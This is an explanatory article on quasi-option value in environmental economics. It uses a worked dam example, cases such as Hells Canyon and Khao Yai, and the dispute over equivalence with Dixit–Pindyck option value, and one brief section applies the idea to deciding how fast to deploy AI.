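# Quasi-option value, irreversible choices and the decision to deploy AI

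## What problem was quasi-option value introduced to solve?

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the gain from being able to learn something before making a choice if one does not take an irreversible step today. Economists introduced it in 1974 to correct a mistake in how governments decided whether to dam rivers and clear forests. Others have since applied the same reasoning to genetically modified crops, climate policy and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

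A small example shows the mistake. A government is deciding whether to dam a river. If it builds now, it gains 1 in the first period (say, $100 million over ten years). In the second period, the dam is worth +10 if demand for power has grown and salmon can get past it, or −8 if the fishery collapses and cheaper power becomes available. The two outcomes are equally likely, and nobody yet knows which will occur. Once built, the dam can't be removed. If the government waits, it can still build at the start of the second period, when it will know which outcome to expect.

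An analyst who follows ordinary cost-benefit practice adds up the gains and losses from building the dam and recommends it if the total is above zero. Half of +10 plus half of −8 is +1, and adding the 1 from the first period makes building worth 2. Not building is worth 0, so the analyst recommends building.

The analyst did the arithmetic correctly but compared only building now with never building. Most cost-benefit studies do the same, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to the method. The government can also wait to learn which case holds. It then gives up the 1, but it builds only in the good case, for +10, and loses nothing in the bad case. Waiting is therefore worth half of 10, or 5, compared with 2 for building now.

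### The terms in the argument

The totals above are expected values, calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. An expected value is an average and need not match any possible outcome. For example, the dam will never actually be worth +1 in its second period. Someone who ranks options by expected value alone is risk neutral, and would be indifferent between a certain +1 and an even gamble between +10 and −8.

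Most real studies also discount, which means they give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At 9 percent a year, a dollar due in fifty years is worth little more than a cent today. The dam example leaves out discounting so that its result doesn't depend on impatience.

The "even chances" are a degree of belief, a measure of how confident the government is given what it knows. There is only one river and one dam, so the probability of one half cannot be a record of how often such dams fail. It should change when evidence comes in. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describes the general problem as one in which a decision-maker starts with probabilities, observes a signal correlated with the truth, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

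Suppose the signal is a fish study that is right four times in five. Across ten such rivers, five good and five bad, the study would give correct warnings for four of the bad ones and a false warning for one of the good ones. Four of the five warnings would be correct, so after a warning the government should put the chance of the bad case at 80 percent. The dam's expected value in the second period then falls to −4.4, and the government abandons it. After a reassuring result, the expected value is +6.4, and the government builds. Since the two results are equally likely, waiting for the study is worth 3.2, which is still better than the 2 from building at once.

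Before the study is finished, the government has no more reason to expect bad news than good, since the possible revised beliefs, 80 percent and 20 percent, average out to the 50 percent it started with. Waiting is worthwhile because the government can act on either result. Graham-Tomasi likewise argues that the prospect of better research is a reason to conserve more tropical rainforest now, even though the research may show that the forest is worth less than people had thought.

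The term "irreversible" caused the most trouble. An irreversible decision is one that cannot be undone later, or can be undone only at a cost that matters to the decision. In *Reflections on Irreversibility*, Fisher (2000) recalled that when he and John Krutilla began to emphasize irreversibility in the early 1970s, some economists replied that everything is irreversible, because time does not run backwards. Others replied that nothing is, because enough money and engineering can reverse any project, or people can find a substitute for what they lost.

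Fisher answered by describing what removing a dam involves. Sediment has built up behind it, and the waterlogged banks may slide as the reservoir drains. The valley that emerges differs from the one that was flooded, and people who care whether a canyon is authentic will not accept a copy. He granted that burning coal in place of hydropower is also irreversible, but other fuels can replace coal, whereas the Grand Canyon may have no good substitute. He also said that irreversibility changes the calculation of whether to build a dam, but that the calculation can still favour building it.

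### Parks, wilderness and Hells Canyon

The idea grew out of a dispute over what counts as a benefit. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that subsidising some goods that private firms cannot supply at a profit may benefit the public. For example, many people who have never visited a park would pay something to keep the chance of visiting, but ticket sales collect none of that money. Later work traced Weisbrod's "option value" to people's dislike of risk, so it differs from quasi-option value despite the similar name.

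John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, took up Weisbrod's point in a 1967 article, "Conservation Reconsidered". Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, describes how Krutilla came to this view. In 1958 he had co-written a book comparing rival plans for damming Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon. The comparison covered power, flood control and navigation, but left the wilderness out of the calculation of efficiency. By 1967 he thought this was wrong, because the loss of a canyon to people who value it is as real as the money spent on concrete. He added that a society that preserves a landscape can still develop it later, whereas development cannot be undone.

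He soon had a test case in the same canyon. In 1964 the Federal Power Commission had confirmed a licence for four private utilities to build another dam there, at High Mountain Sheep. The Interior Department had asked the Commission in 1960 to delay the decision. It expected power from a treaty with Canada to cover the region's needs for some years, and it wanted to use that time to study whether salmon and steelhead could get past such dams. The case closely resembled the dam example, with a possible permanent loss, a study under way and little lost by waiting. In *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the Commission, which now had to consider both deferral and "whether any dam should be constructed".

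Krutilla testified before the Commission in 1969, and Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti published the analysis in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972). A conventional study would have favoured the dam, comparing its benefits of about $2.9 million a year with roughly $900,000 a year from fishing and hunting in the undammed canyon. The three economists argued that the dam's advantage would shrink as better technology lowered the cost of other power sources, while the canyon's value would rise because demand for wild places was growing fast. Given those trends and a discount rate of 9 percent, preservation needed to be worth only about $80,000 in its first year to match the dam over the long run. They estimated that it was worth about eleven times that. Their value for a day's fishing was a judgement, since nobody had done a systematic demand study, but only an enormous error in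 it would have changed the result.

This calculation leaves out learning, though, because the authors treated their forecast trends as known. They concluded that if the dam was worth building at all, the utilities should build it immediately, which is surprising because they are now associated with waiting. The conclusion follows from their assumptions, since postponing a project gains nothing if the case for it can only get worse and everyone already knows this. On uncertainty, they said only that some early findings pointed to a further adjustment in favour of preservation.

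### The two papers of 1974

Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out that adjustment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They started from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated a matter of chance as though it were certain. They claimed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs will, in certain important cases, lower the activity's net benefit and so justify some restriction of it.

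Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, gives a simplified version of the reasoning. A planner decides how much of a forest to develop today, then learns whether development is good or bad in the long run, then decides about the rest. If the planner can reverse today's development, the two decisions are separate, and today's depends only on whether the immediate benefit is positive. If the planner cannot reverse it, the immediate benefit must exceed the expected loss from being stuck with the development in the bad case. For the dam, that loss is half of 8, or 4, and the gain from building early is only 1, so the government should wait. If the gain were 5, it should build early.

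Claude Henry, a French economist, independently reached much the same result in the same year. He found that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average, then solves the problem as if nothing were uncertain, takes the irreversible option too often, because this method ignores the better information that will come later. He called this the irreversibility effect. Henry (1974) considered irreplaceable assets in a companion paper, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

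Neither result assumes that the planner dislikes risk, and this was the main advance on Weisbrod. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that even a planner who cares only about average outcomes should hold back from an irreversible choice, when those averages include what the planner will be able to do with new information.

### The three ingredients

The effect requires uncertainty, irreversibility, and learning before the later choice. The dam example shows what happens when any of these is missing.

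Without uncertainty, the government can decide today. If it already knows that the dam will be worth +10, it should build now and collect 11, since waiting would bring only 10. If it knows that the dam will be worth −8, it should never build.

If the uncertainty remains but a crew can remove the dam and restore the river for free, the government should build at once, collect the early gain of 1, and remove the dam only in the bad case. That plan is worth 6, while waiting is still worth 5. Building now remains better as long as removal costs less than 2, and above 2 waiting is better. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and the choice depends on how large the cost of reversing a decision is relative to the gain from acting early.

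If the government learns nothing before the second period, it faces the same even odds as in the first. The best it can do then is build for an expected 1, when it could have expected 2 by starting earlier. The OECD chapter states that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. News also has no value if it comes after the second decision or could not change it. For example, if the bad case were worth +1 instead of −8, the government would build whatever it heard.

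When all three ingredients are present, there is a reason to wait, but it may be weak. The OECD describes a study by Bulte and colleagues of tropical forest in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than properly pricing the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and its growing scarcity.

### Why people now make the argument about AI

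*Option value*, an introductory guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that members of that community have used the idea to argue for reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A similar argument can be made about AI. Companies are deploying systems whose worst effects are unknown and may be partly irreversible, and researchers are trying to learn more, so calls to go slower resemble the argument in the Interior Department's letter about the salmon. Whether that argument applies to AI depends on facts that the dam example assumes. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post from the same community, lists some of the conditions: reversibility comes in degrees, delay can shrink the benefits or miss a window altogether, and delay helps only if the decision-maker will know more later or the action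 itself will have improved. For AI, the argument therefore depends on which steps in deployment people could not reverse, and what it would take to reverse the others. It also depends on whether the danger shows up with time and laboratory study or only once the systems are widely used, and whether evidence about it has come early enough to change a decision. Finally, it matters how much people lose in the meantime, whether they get it later or never, and whether any one developer or government can really wait if its rivals do not.

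## How is quasi-option value calculated?

In the dam example, waiting is worth 5 and building now is worth 2. The difference of 3 is the benefit of learning minus the loss from starting late. The quasi-option value is the benefit of learning alone, so to calculate it we also need to know what waiting would be worth if the government learned nothing in the meantime.

### The two-period model

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out the calculation in notation that Hanemann had devised a few years earlier. Its planner decides how much wild land to develop in each of two periods, but the same notation works for the dam. The first decision is d₁, which equals 1 if the government builds now and 0 if it waits. B₁(d₁) is the benefit in the first period, which the government knows in advance. B₂ is the benefit in the second period, which depends on whether there is a dam by then (1 if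 so, 0 if not) and on an unknown, θ. This unknown covers the salmon, the price of power and anything else that distinguishes the good case from the bad. E[ ] means the expected value of the expression in brackets, and max{ } means the largest item in the braces.

If the government waits and learns nothing, it has to make its second choice on averages. The expected total is then

V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

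If it waits and learns θ before choosing, it can pick the better option in each case, and the average comes afterwards:

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Quasi-option value is the difference between the two, V̂(0) − V∗(0).

Waiting brings nothing in the first period, so B₁(0) = 0. Without learning, the government's best option after waiting is to build later, for an expected payoff of 1, so V∗(0) = 1. With learning, waiting is worth the 5 found earlier, so V̂(0) = 5. The quasi-option value is 5 − 1 = 4. Building now is worth 2 with or without learning, because the government can't act on new information once the dam is built.

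So the government should wait, because learning adds 4 and starting late subtracts 1, leaving the net advantage of 3. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) describes quasi-option value as the value of learning conditional on preservation. This condition distinguishes it from the value of information and from Dixit–Pindyck option value, though all three share much of the same arithmetic.

The model assumes that the government learns just as much whether or not it builds. Fisher and Hanemann thought this reasonable for wild land, since people discover a plant's medicinal uses by studying it, and clearing its habitat teaches them nothing. It would be a bad assumption if the government could learn about the salmon only by building the dam and counting them. The model also assumes that the government develops everything or nothing. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989)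 notes that some of the conclusions need modifying when the government can choose an intermediate level of development.

### Why the value is never negative

Suppose the government waits, receives the report on the salmon and throws it away unread. It is then in the same position as a government that learned nothing, and its expected total is V∗(0). A government that reads the report can always do at least this well, because it is free to ignore what it reads. (If the report costs money, the government has to subtract that separately.)

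The proof uses the same idea. Whatever θ turns out to be, the larger of the two benefits is at least as large as either of them, so its average is at least as large as the average of either benefit. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of convex functions.

*Valuation and Management of Tropical Forests* (Albers, Fisher and Hanemann, 1995) gives a small example with two equally likely states of the world. Option Y is worth 5 in the first state and 15 in the second, while option Z is worth 10 and 12. Someone who has to choose before learning the state takes Z, for an average of 11. Someone who can choose afterwards takes Z in the first state and Y in the second, for an average of 12.5, so learning the state before choosing is worth 1.5.

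They then add a third option, X, which pays 9 in one state and 14 in the other. X is never the best choice once the state is known, so choosing afterwards still yields 12.5 on average. But X averages 11.5, which makes it the best choice in advance and reduces the value of learning to 1. Adding an option can therefore make information less valuable, because someone who has a decent compromise available has less need to find out which of the other two options is better.

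### A formula for two outcomes

The dam has only two possible outcomes, which allows a simpler formula. Let the good case bring a gain G with probability p, and the bad case a loss L with probability 1 − p. If the government waits and learns, it builds only in the good case and expects pG. If it waits and doesn't learn, it builds when pG is larger than (1 − p)L and otherwise does nothing, so it expects either pG − (1 − p)L or 0. Subtracting the larger of these from pG gives

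Quasi-option value = min{pG, (1 − p)L}

For the dam, pG is 5 and (1 − p)L is 4, so the value is 4.

The two quantities are the expected losses from two possible mistakes. Suppose the government has to decide without learning whether the dam is good. If it builds, it may be stuck with a bad dam, which gives an expected loss of (1 − p)L. If it doesn't build, it may miss out on a good one, which gives an expected loss of pG. It will choose the option with the smaller expected loss. Full learning would remove that loss, so the quasi-option value equals it.

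The table keeps the dam's payoffs fixed and changes only the chance of the good case.

| Chance of good case | Build now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait, learn everything | Quasi-option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Wait |
| 30% | −1.6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Wait |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Wait |
| 70% | 5.6 | 4.6 | 7 | 2.4 | Wait |
| 90% | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9 | 0.8 | Build now |

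The value is highest, at about 4.4, when the chance of the good case is 4 in 9. At those odds, building late and never building have the same expected value, so a government without news would have no reason to prefer either. The value falls as the odds move away from 4 in 9 in either direction, because the choice becomes more obvious. In the last row, learning still has value, but less than the 1 that the government gives up to get it.

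Spreading the outcomes further apart raises the quasi-option value even if the average stays the same. If the good case were worth +14 and the bad case −12, the dam would still be worth 1 on average in the second period, and building now would still be worth 2. Waiting with learning would be worth 7 instead of 5, and the quasi-option value would rise from 4 to 6.

### The bad news principle

When should the government build now, then? Call the first-period gain g. Building now is worth g + pG − (1 − p)L, and waiting with full learning is worth pG. The term pG appears in both and cancels, so the government should build now only if

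g > (1 − p)L

Dasgupta's forest planner faced the same condition, and the dam fails it, since 1 is less than 4. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the good outcome. If the dam were worth +100 in the good case instead of +10, building now would be worth 47 and waiting would be worth 50, still 3 more. In the good case, the government gets the 100 whether or not it waits, provided the wait doesn't reduce that benefit. Waiting only changes whether the government is stuck with the dam in the bad case.

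Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, found this result while trying to explain why investment swings so much over the business cycle. His rule is to invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that news will reveal the investment as a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. In one of his examples, an economy that imports energy faces a new cartel of exporters. Investors don't know how long the cartel will last, so they can't tell whether to buy machines that use energy or machines that save it. Investment can collapse until the answer is clearer, even though buying machines looks better in every period than holding on to the money.

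Expected profit is therefore also a poor guide to when to commit. The dam with the +100 outcome has an expected value of 47, but building it should wait. A project that gains 1 now and later either gains 2 or loses 1, with equal chances, has an expected value of only 1.5, but it should start immediately because the expected loss from being unable to reverse it is just 0.5.

The result became known as the "bad news principle" after the version that Bernanke published in 1983. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) extends it to a firm whose possible profit moves up or down a step in every period, indefinitely. The firm should enter once profit reaches a certain threshold, and that threshold doesn't depend on the profits above it. For example, a price cap that applies only when profits are very high makes the project less valuable but doesn't change when the firm should start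 it. *Investment under Uncertainty* (List and Haigh, 2010) reports experiments in which students and professional traders behaved broadly in line with the principle, though I wouldn't expect most investors to find it obvious.

The hurdle (1 − p)L equals the quasi-option value only when the government would build without any news. At a 30 percent chance of the good case, the hurdle is 5.6 and the quasi-option value is 3. The other 2.6 is the expected loss from having a dam at those odds, which a conventional analyst would already have counted. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, proposed calling the hurdle a "quasi-option tax" to distinguish it from the quasi-option value. An official who looked only at the first-period gain would make the right choice if charged this amount for building early.

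Graham-Tomasi's version of the hurdle also includes discounting, which lowers the hurdle because the loss comes later than the gain. If the first period lasts ten years and the discount rate is 9 percent a year, the dam's hurdle falls from 4 to about 1.7. That is still more than 1, so the government should wait. At discount rates above roughly 15 percent a year, the hurdle falls below 1 and the government should build now.

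### When the news may be wrong

So far the government has learned everything by waiting. Suppose instead that it commissions a study that never classifies a good river as bad but may miss a bad one. Let λ be the detection probability, the chance that the study identifies a bad river before the government commits.

In the good case the government builds and gets 10. In the bad case it abandons the dam with probability λ, and otherwise builds it and loses 8. Waiting is therefore worth 5 − 4(1 − λ), or

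1 + 4λ

The expected value of waiting is 1 + 4λ, which is 1 without learning (λ = 0) and 5 when λ = 1. The quasi-option value is 4λ. Building now is worth 2, so waiting is better only if λ is greater than 0.25.

That threshold is low enough that a study that missed seven bad rivers in ten would meet it, because the government gives up so little by waiting. If the first-period gain were 3 instead of 1, λ would have to exceed 0.75, and if it were more than 4, even a perfect study would not justify the delay. In general, as long as the government would build without any news, λ has to exceed the first-period gain divided by (1 − p)L.

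A study this weak (λ = 0.25) also misses three in four bad cases. A clean report lowers the chance of the bad case only from 50 to about 43 percent, so the government will rightly go ahead. When the study has missed a bad case, the government will build the dam anyway, a period later than it could have.

False alarms also reduce the value of waiting, because they lead the government to reject good dams. The fish study in the earlier example was right four times in five about both kinds of river, so it correctly identified 80 percent of the bad ones but wrongly classed 20 percent of the good ones as bad. Without the false alarms, waiting for the study would be worth 1 + 4 × 0.8, or 4.2. With them, the government misses out on a good dam one time in ten, which reduces the value by 1 to the 3.2 found before.

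A false alarm can lead the government to give up a good dam, so the size of the good outcome matters again. If the good case were worth +30, waiting for this study would be worth 11.2 and building now would be worth 12, so the government should build now. This is consistent with Bernanke's rule if "bad news" means a warning from the study rather than the bad outcome itself. After a warning, there is still a 20 percent chance that the river is good. With the good case worth +30, building after a warning would therefore lose only 0.4 on average, so the government would have little reason to regret having built early.

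### Estimates from real forests

Fisher and Hanemann applied the method to a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial and immune to several major viruses, and breeders might use it to produce a cheaper crop if nobody clears its habitat first. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preservation would bring any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion a year, and a 90 percent chance that development would, with a maximum of $7 billion. Although the expected future benefit was $3.1 billion from development and only about $0.8 billion from preservation, the quasi-option value was still $328 million. The current benefits of development would have to exceed those of preservation by more than that amount to justify developing the land.

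They called the example partly hypothetical, and its weakest part is the figure for development. They chose it to be about as large as the benefit of the corn, but $7 billion a year seems far too much for a remote mountainside. The example usefully demonstrates the method, but I would not rely on the $328 million figure.

Albers and colleagues used better data, from Khao Yai National Park in Thailand. They divided about 2,100 square kilometres into four plots: an outer edge that farmers had encroached on, a band of forest inside it, the forested centre, and a small piece of unprotected land that the park might annex. Each plot could have one of three uses in each of three twelve-year periods. Preservation left every later use open. An intermediate use, small-scale shifting farming and gathering, ruled out a return to preservation. Development, meaning permanent farms and eucalyptus plantations,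 ruled out both other uses from then on.

In the model, the value of farming and timber was fixed, while the value of preservation could be high, if the park kept a viable population of elephants, or low, if tourism fell sharply. The chance of the high value was set at 50 percent in the second period and 25 percent in the third. The comparison was between a traditional manager, who planned using the averages of the uncertain values, and a foresighted manager, who allowed for learning at the start of each period what preservation was worth in that period.

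At a discount rate of 10 percent, the two managers agreed about three of the plots. Both developed the degraded edge, put the small outside piece to intermediate use and preserved the inner band. They disagreed about the centre, which covers 1,043 square kilometres. The traditional manager developed it, halving the parkland, and the foresighted manager preserved it. The option value was only 1.6 percent of the total value the foresighted manager got from the park, but it was enough to change the decision about the centre because development and preservation there were almost equally good when judged on average values.

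The result also depends on the discount rate and on how long the eucalyptus lasts. With no discounting, the traditional manager also preserved the centre, and at a discount rate of 20 percent both managers gave up preservation everywhere. If the eucalyptus failed after two periods, as it might on such poor soil, the traditional manager again preserved the centre. When Albers and colleagues let information from the second period help predict the third, the option value rose by 8 percent, but the foresighted manager's choices stayed the same. They described the study as an illustration rather than a full empirical analysis, since some of the data were missing and the probabilities were only meant to be plausible. The study does show that learning can change a close decision, though an error about the soil or the discount rate could change it just as easily.

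### Why there are so few estimates

Graham-Tomasi remarked in a 1993 chapter that few people had tried to apply the idea to data, and the OECD guide still found only a handful of studies in 2018. This is partly because the calculation requires more information than an ordinary study, which needs only the average value of a forest. The analyst must know the whole range of values the forest might turn out to have, the probability of each, and how much of the uncertainty research will remove before the next decision. For the corn, Fisher and Hanemann noted that someone would have to survey the area, inventory its species and then guess the odds that any of them would ever be useful.

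The other reason is that a planner who can work out the best sequence of decisions doesn't need to know the quasi-option value. The OECD guide quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, which points out that such a planner already knows what to do, so calculating quasi-option value separately "would be redundant". In the dam example, the government only needs to compare 5 with 2. The 4 is how much it would lose by waiting and then ignoring the news, which mainly matters to someone checking a conventional study that left out learning.

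Some economists have used surveys instead. The OECD guide describes one by Corrigan and colleagues about cleaning up Clear Lake, in Iowa, which measured how much less people would pay if they had to commit now than if they could wait a year to learn more. The difference was more than 75 percent of what they would pay in total. That share is far larger than the 1.6 percent at Khao Yai, but the two are hard to compare. The survey had only 158 respondents and measured their reluctance to commit their own money, whereas the Thai study calculated what a planner would gain across a whole park.

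## How does it differ from Dixit–Pindyck option value and from risk aversion?

Two other quantities share the name "option value". The one from finance measures what an investor gains from being able to choose when to invest. Weisbrod's measures what people would pay to keep a park they may never visit. The OECD guide calls the naming confusing, and it has misled specialists. Fisher himself argued for some years that the financial version and quasi-option value were the same, but in the dam example the financial version is 3 and quasi-option value is 4.

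### The value of choosing the date

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the financial version in a 1994 book on investment. They compared a chance to invest with a call option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Similarly, a firm with a site and a building permit can pay for its factory now or later, but can't get the money back afterwards. Dixit–Pindyck option value is the value of being free to choose when to invest, compared with having to invest now or never.

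Their standard example is a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) calculates both values for this example. A widget sells for 200 this year, and from next year the price will be permanently 300 or 100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected net value of 600, so a firm that had to choose now or never would build. If the firm can wait a year to see the price, it builds only at 300, and the opportunity is worth 773. The freedom to choose the date is therefore worth the difference, 173.

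The quasi-option value of the same factory is 227, the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting. A firm that waited a year and learned nothing would still build, but the project would be worth 545 instead of 773. The delay itself costs the firm 55, because building now is worth 600. Subtracting 55 from 227 gives 173 again (differences of 1 are due to rounding).

In the dam example, waiting for the news is worth 5. A government that had to choose now or never would build, which is worth 2, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 5 − 2 = 3. The postponement value is the gain or loss from acting later when nothing new is learned in between. Building late without news is worth 1 and building now is worth 2, so the postponement value is 1 − 2 = −1. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 4 also gives 3.

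The value of information is the value of the best plan with learning minus the value of the best plan without it. A government that expected no news would build now, which is worth 2, and one that expected news would wait, which is worth 5, so the value of information is also 3. It equals the Dixit–Pindyck value only because a government that expects no news gains nothing from being able to wait.

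Now suppose the dam would lose 0.5 in the first period instead of gaining 1, perhaps because its power has too few customers yet. Building now is then worth 0.5, while waiting is worth 1 without news and 5 with it. The quasi-option value is still 4, since it doesn't depend on the first-period gain. The Dixit–Pindyck value rises to 4.5, because the government benefits from the news and also avoids the early loss. The value of information is 4, because a government without news would now wait too.

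The table adds two more versions, one in which the first-period gain is 5 and one in which the gain is still 1 but the good case has only a 30 percent chance. Never building is worth 0 in every version.

| Version of the dam | Build now | Wait, no news | Wait, with news | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-period gain of 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
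| First-period loss of 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| First-period gain of 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain of 1, good case 30% likely | −1.6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When the first-period gain is 5, the quasi-option value is still 4, although the government should build at once. The other two values are zero, because neither the freedom to wait nor the news would change what the government does.

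The value of information never exceeds the quasi-option value in the table, and Hanemann showed that this holds whenever the choice is all or nothing. Quasi-option value assumes that the government has not built. The value of information keeps building now as an option, and having a good alternative reduces the loss from staying ignorant. The 2015 finance paper says Hanemann was wrong about this because the Dixit–Pindyck value can exceed the quasi-option value. It can, as the version of the dam with the 4.5 shows, but the paper treats the Dixit–Pindyck value and the value of information as the same quantity. The value of information in that version is only 4, so Hanemann's result stands.

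### The dispute over equivalence

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two option values were formally equivalent, and published the argument in a journal in 2000. He had a practical reason to want equivalence, since it would let environmental economists use the large body of results that came with Dixit and Pindyck's theory, including the mathematics of financial options.

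In his proof, Fisher wrote the Dixit–Pindyck value as the difference between two maxima. For the dam, the first is the larger of 2 (build now) and 5 (wait and learn), and the second is the larger of 2 (build now) and 1 (wait and learn nothing). Fisher cancelled building now because it appears in both, which leaves 5 − 1 = 4, the quasi-option value. That step is valid only if building now is worth less than waiting in both comparisons, and here it is worth more than waiting without learning. The second maximum is therefore 2, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 5 − 2 = 3.

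Fisher also changed the comparison. Dixit and Pindyck's investor must invest now or never, and never investing is worth zero. Fisher replaced "never" with "later, without news", reasoning that an environmental planner who holds off today can still develop the land tomorrow. With that change, his expression gives the value of information even before the faulty cancellation.

Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the flaws in the proof. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and the postponement value. For the dam, these are 4 and −1, which add up to 3. The split also shows a gap in Fisher's verbal argument. He wrote that postponing would gain nothing if there were no learning, but if the dam loses 0.5 in its first period, the government gains 0.5 by postponing even if it learns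 nothing.

Before that note reached print, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) partly defended Fisher in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* They suggested that he had tacitly assumed a planner who would wait in the first period with or without news. Building now is then worth less than waiting in both comparisons, so the cancellation is legitimate. The dam with the early loss fits this case because waiting without news is worth 1 and building now only 0.5, and Fisher's expression correctly gives 4. But this result still relies on his changed comparison. If the comparison is with a choice of now or never, the answer is 4.5. The two values coincide under either comparison when the good case is only 30 percent likely, because a government without news would then never build.

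Fisher (2005) answered Mensink and Requate's 2005 note with a one-page reply under his original title. According to the 2015 finance paper, he conceded that the two values are equal only in special cases. Also in 2005, Mäler and Fisher's *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* still described them as two sides of the same coin, but added that an option to postpone can be valuable even without new information.

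### Which value to use

Traeger noticed that Mensink and Requate's split also has limits, because it assumes that waiting is best when news is coming and that an investor who had to choose now or never would invest. The dam with a 30 percent chance of the good case doesn't meet the second assumption. Its quasi-option value is 3 and its postponement value is 1.6, since waiting avoids an expected loss of that size, but its Dixit–Pindyck value is 3 rather than their sum of 4.6. The Dixit–Pindyck value leaves out the 1.6 because a government that had to choose now or never would reject the dam and avoid that loss anyway.

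His general formula uses one more quantity, the "simple option value". This is what the chance to build later is worth without any news, compared with never building. For the original dam it is 1. Writing QOV for quasi-option value, SOV for simple option value and NPV for the net present value of building now rather than never, his result amounts to

Dixit–Pindyck value = max{0, QOV + SOV − max{NPV, 0}}

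For the original dam this is 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, and it also reproduces the other three rows of the table.

Each value has its own decision rule. With the Dixit–Pindyck value, the government waits if the value is above zero. If the value is zero, the government builds now when the net present value is positive and otherwise drops the project. With the quasi-option value (QOV), the government builds now only if the net present value is larger than QOV + SOV. The SOV is easy to forget. If the first-period gain were 3.5, building now would be worth 4.5, and an official who compared that only with the QOV of 4 would approve the dam. That would be a mistake, because waiting is worth 5.

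One of Traeger's examples shows how impatience affects the decision to wait. A project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so its net present value is 1. Delay multiplies costs and benefits by a discount factor. If that factor is 0.9, the chance to invest later without new information is worth 0.9, and learning adds 0.45 by avoiding the cost of a failure half the time. The total of 1.35 exceeds the value of investing now, so the investor should wait. At a factor of 0.5 the total is 0.75, so the investor should go ahead, even though learning would still have some value. Whichever rule the investor uses, waiting is better only if the factor is above two-thirds.

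The 2015 finance paper recommends using only the Dixit–Pindyck value. Options traders call this the "time value" of an option, which is its worth beyond the profit from using it today. Quasi-option value corresponds to a more unusual contract, which pays the value of a call (a right to buy) or a put (a right to sell), whichever is lower. This is equivalent to the formula min{pG, (1 − p)L}, with the call worth pG = 5 and the put worth (1 − p)L = 4. The paper argues that quasi-option value doesn't respond to the benefits available today, needs a fixed date for the arrival of news, and leads to the right decision only after a correction that reproduces the Dixit–Pindyck result.

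These are good reasons not to use quasi-option value alone to decide whether to build. Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value is the simpler rule, but he thinks the approach that uses quasi-option value tells a decision-maker more about the trade-off. Consider a second dam that will certainly be worth 4 in the second period but costs 3 more to build now than later. Building it now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 4, so its Dixit–Pindyck value is 3, the same as for the original dam. Without the fish study, the government should build the original dam at once but still wait to build the second. Anyone who argues for delay because people will learn something needs to know which case applies, and the Dixit–Pindyck value doesn't distinguish them.

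### Disliking risk

The dam has a quasi-option value of 4 even for a government that is not risk-averse. A person can also be averse to the dam's risk when its quasi-option value is zero.

Suppose a private owner with wealth of 20 can build the dam, and no news will arrive before the second period. Her satisfaction rises with the square root of her wealth, so each extra unit matters less to her than the one before. If she builds now, she ends up with 31 in the good case and 13 in the bad one, or 22 on average. The average of the two square roots is about 4.59, which is the square root of 21.04, so she would be as happy with a certain 21.04 as with the dam. She therefore values building at 1.04 instead of the average gain of 2, and the difference of 0.96 is her risk premium.

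This premium gives her no reason to wait, because by the second period she would have learned nothing and would face the same risk without the early gain of 1. So she builds now. If her wealth were only 10, the dam would leave her with 21 or 3, which she would value slightly below the 10 she already has. She would reject it now and, for the same reason, later. Risk aversion alone can make someone reject a gamble permanently, while quasi-option value favours waiting for the news.

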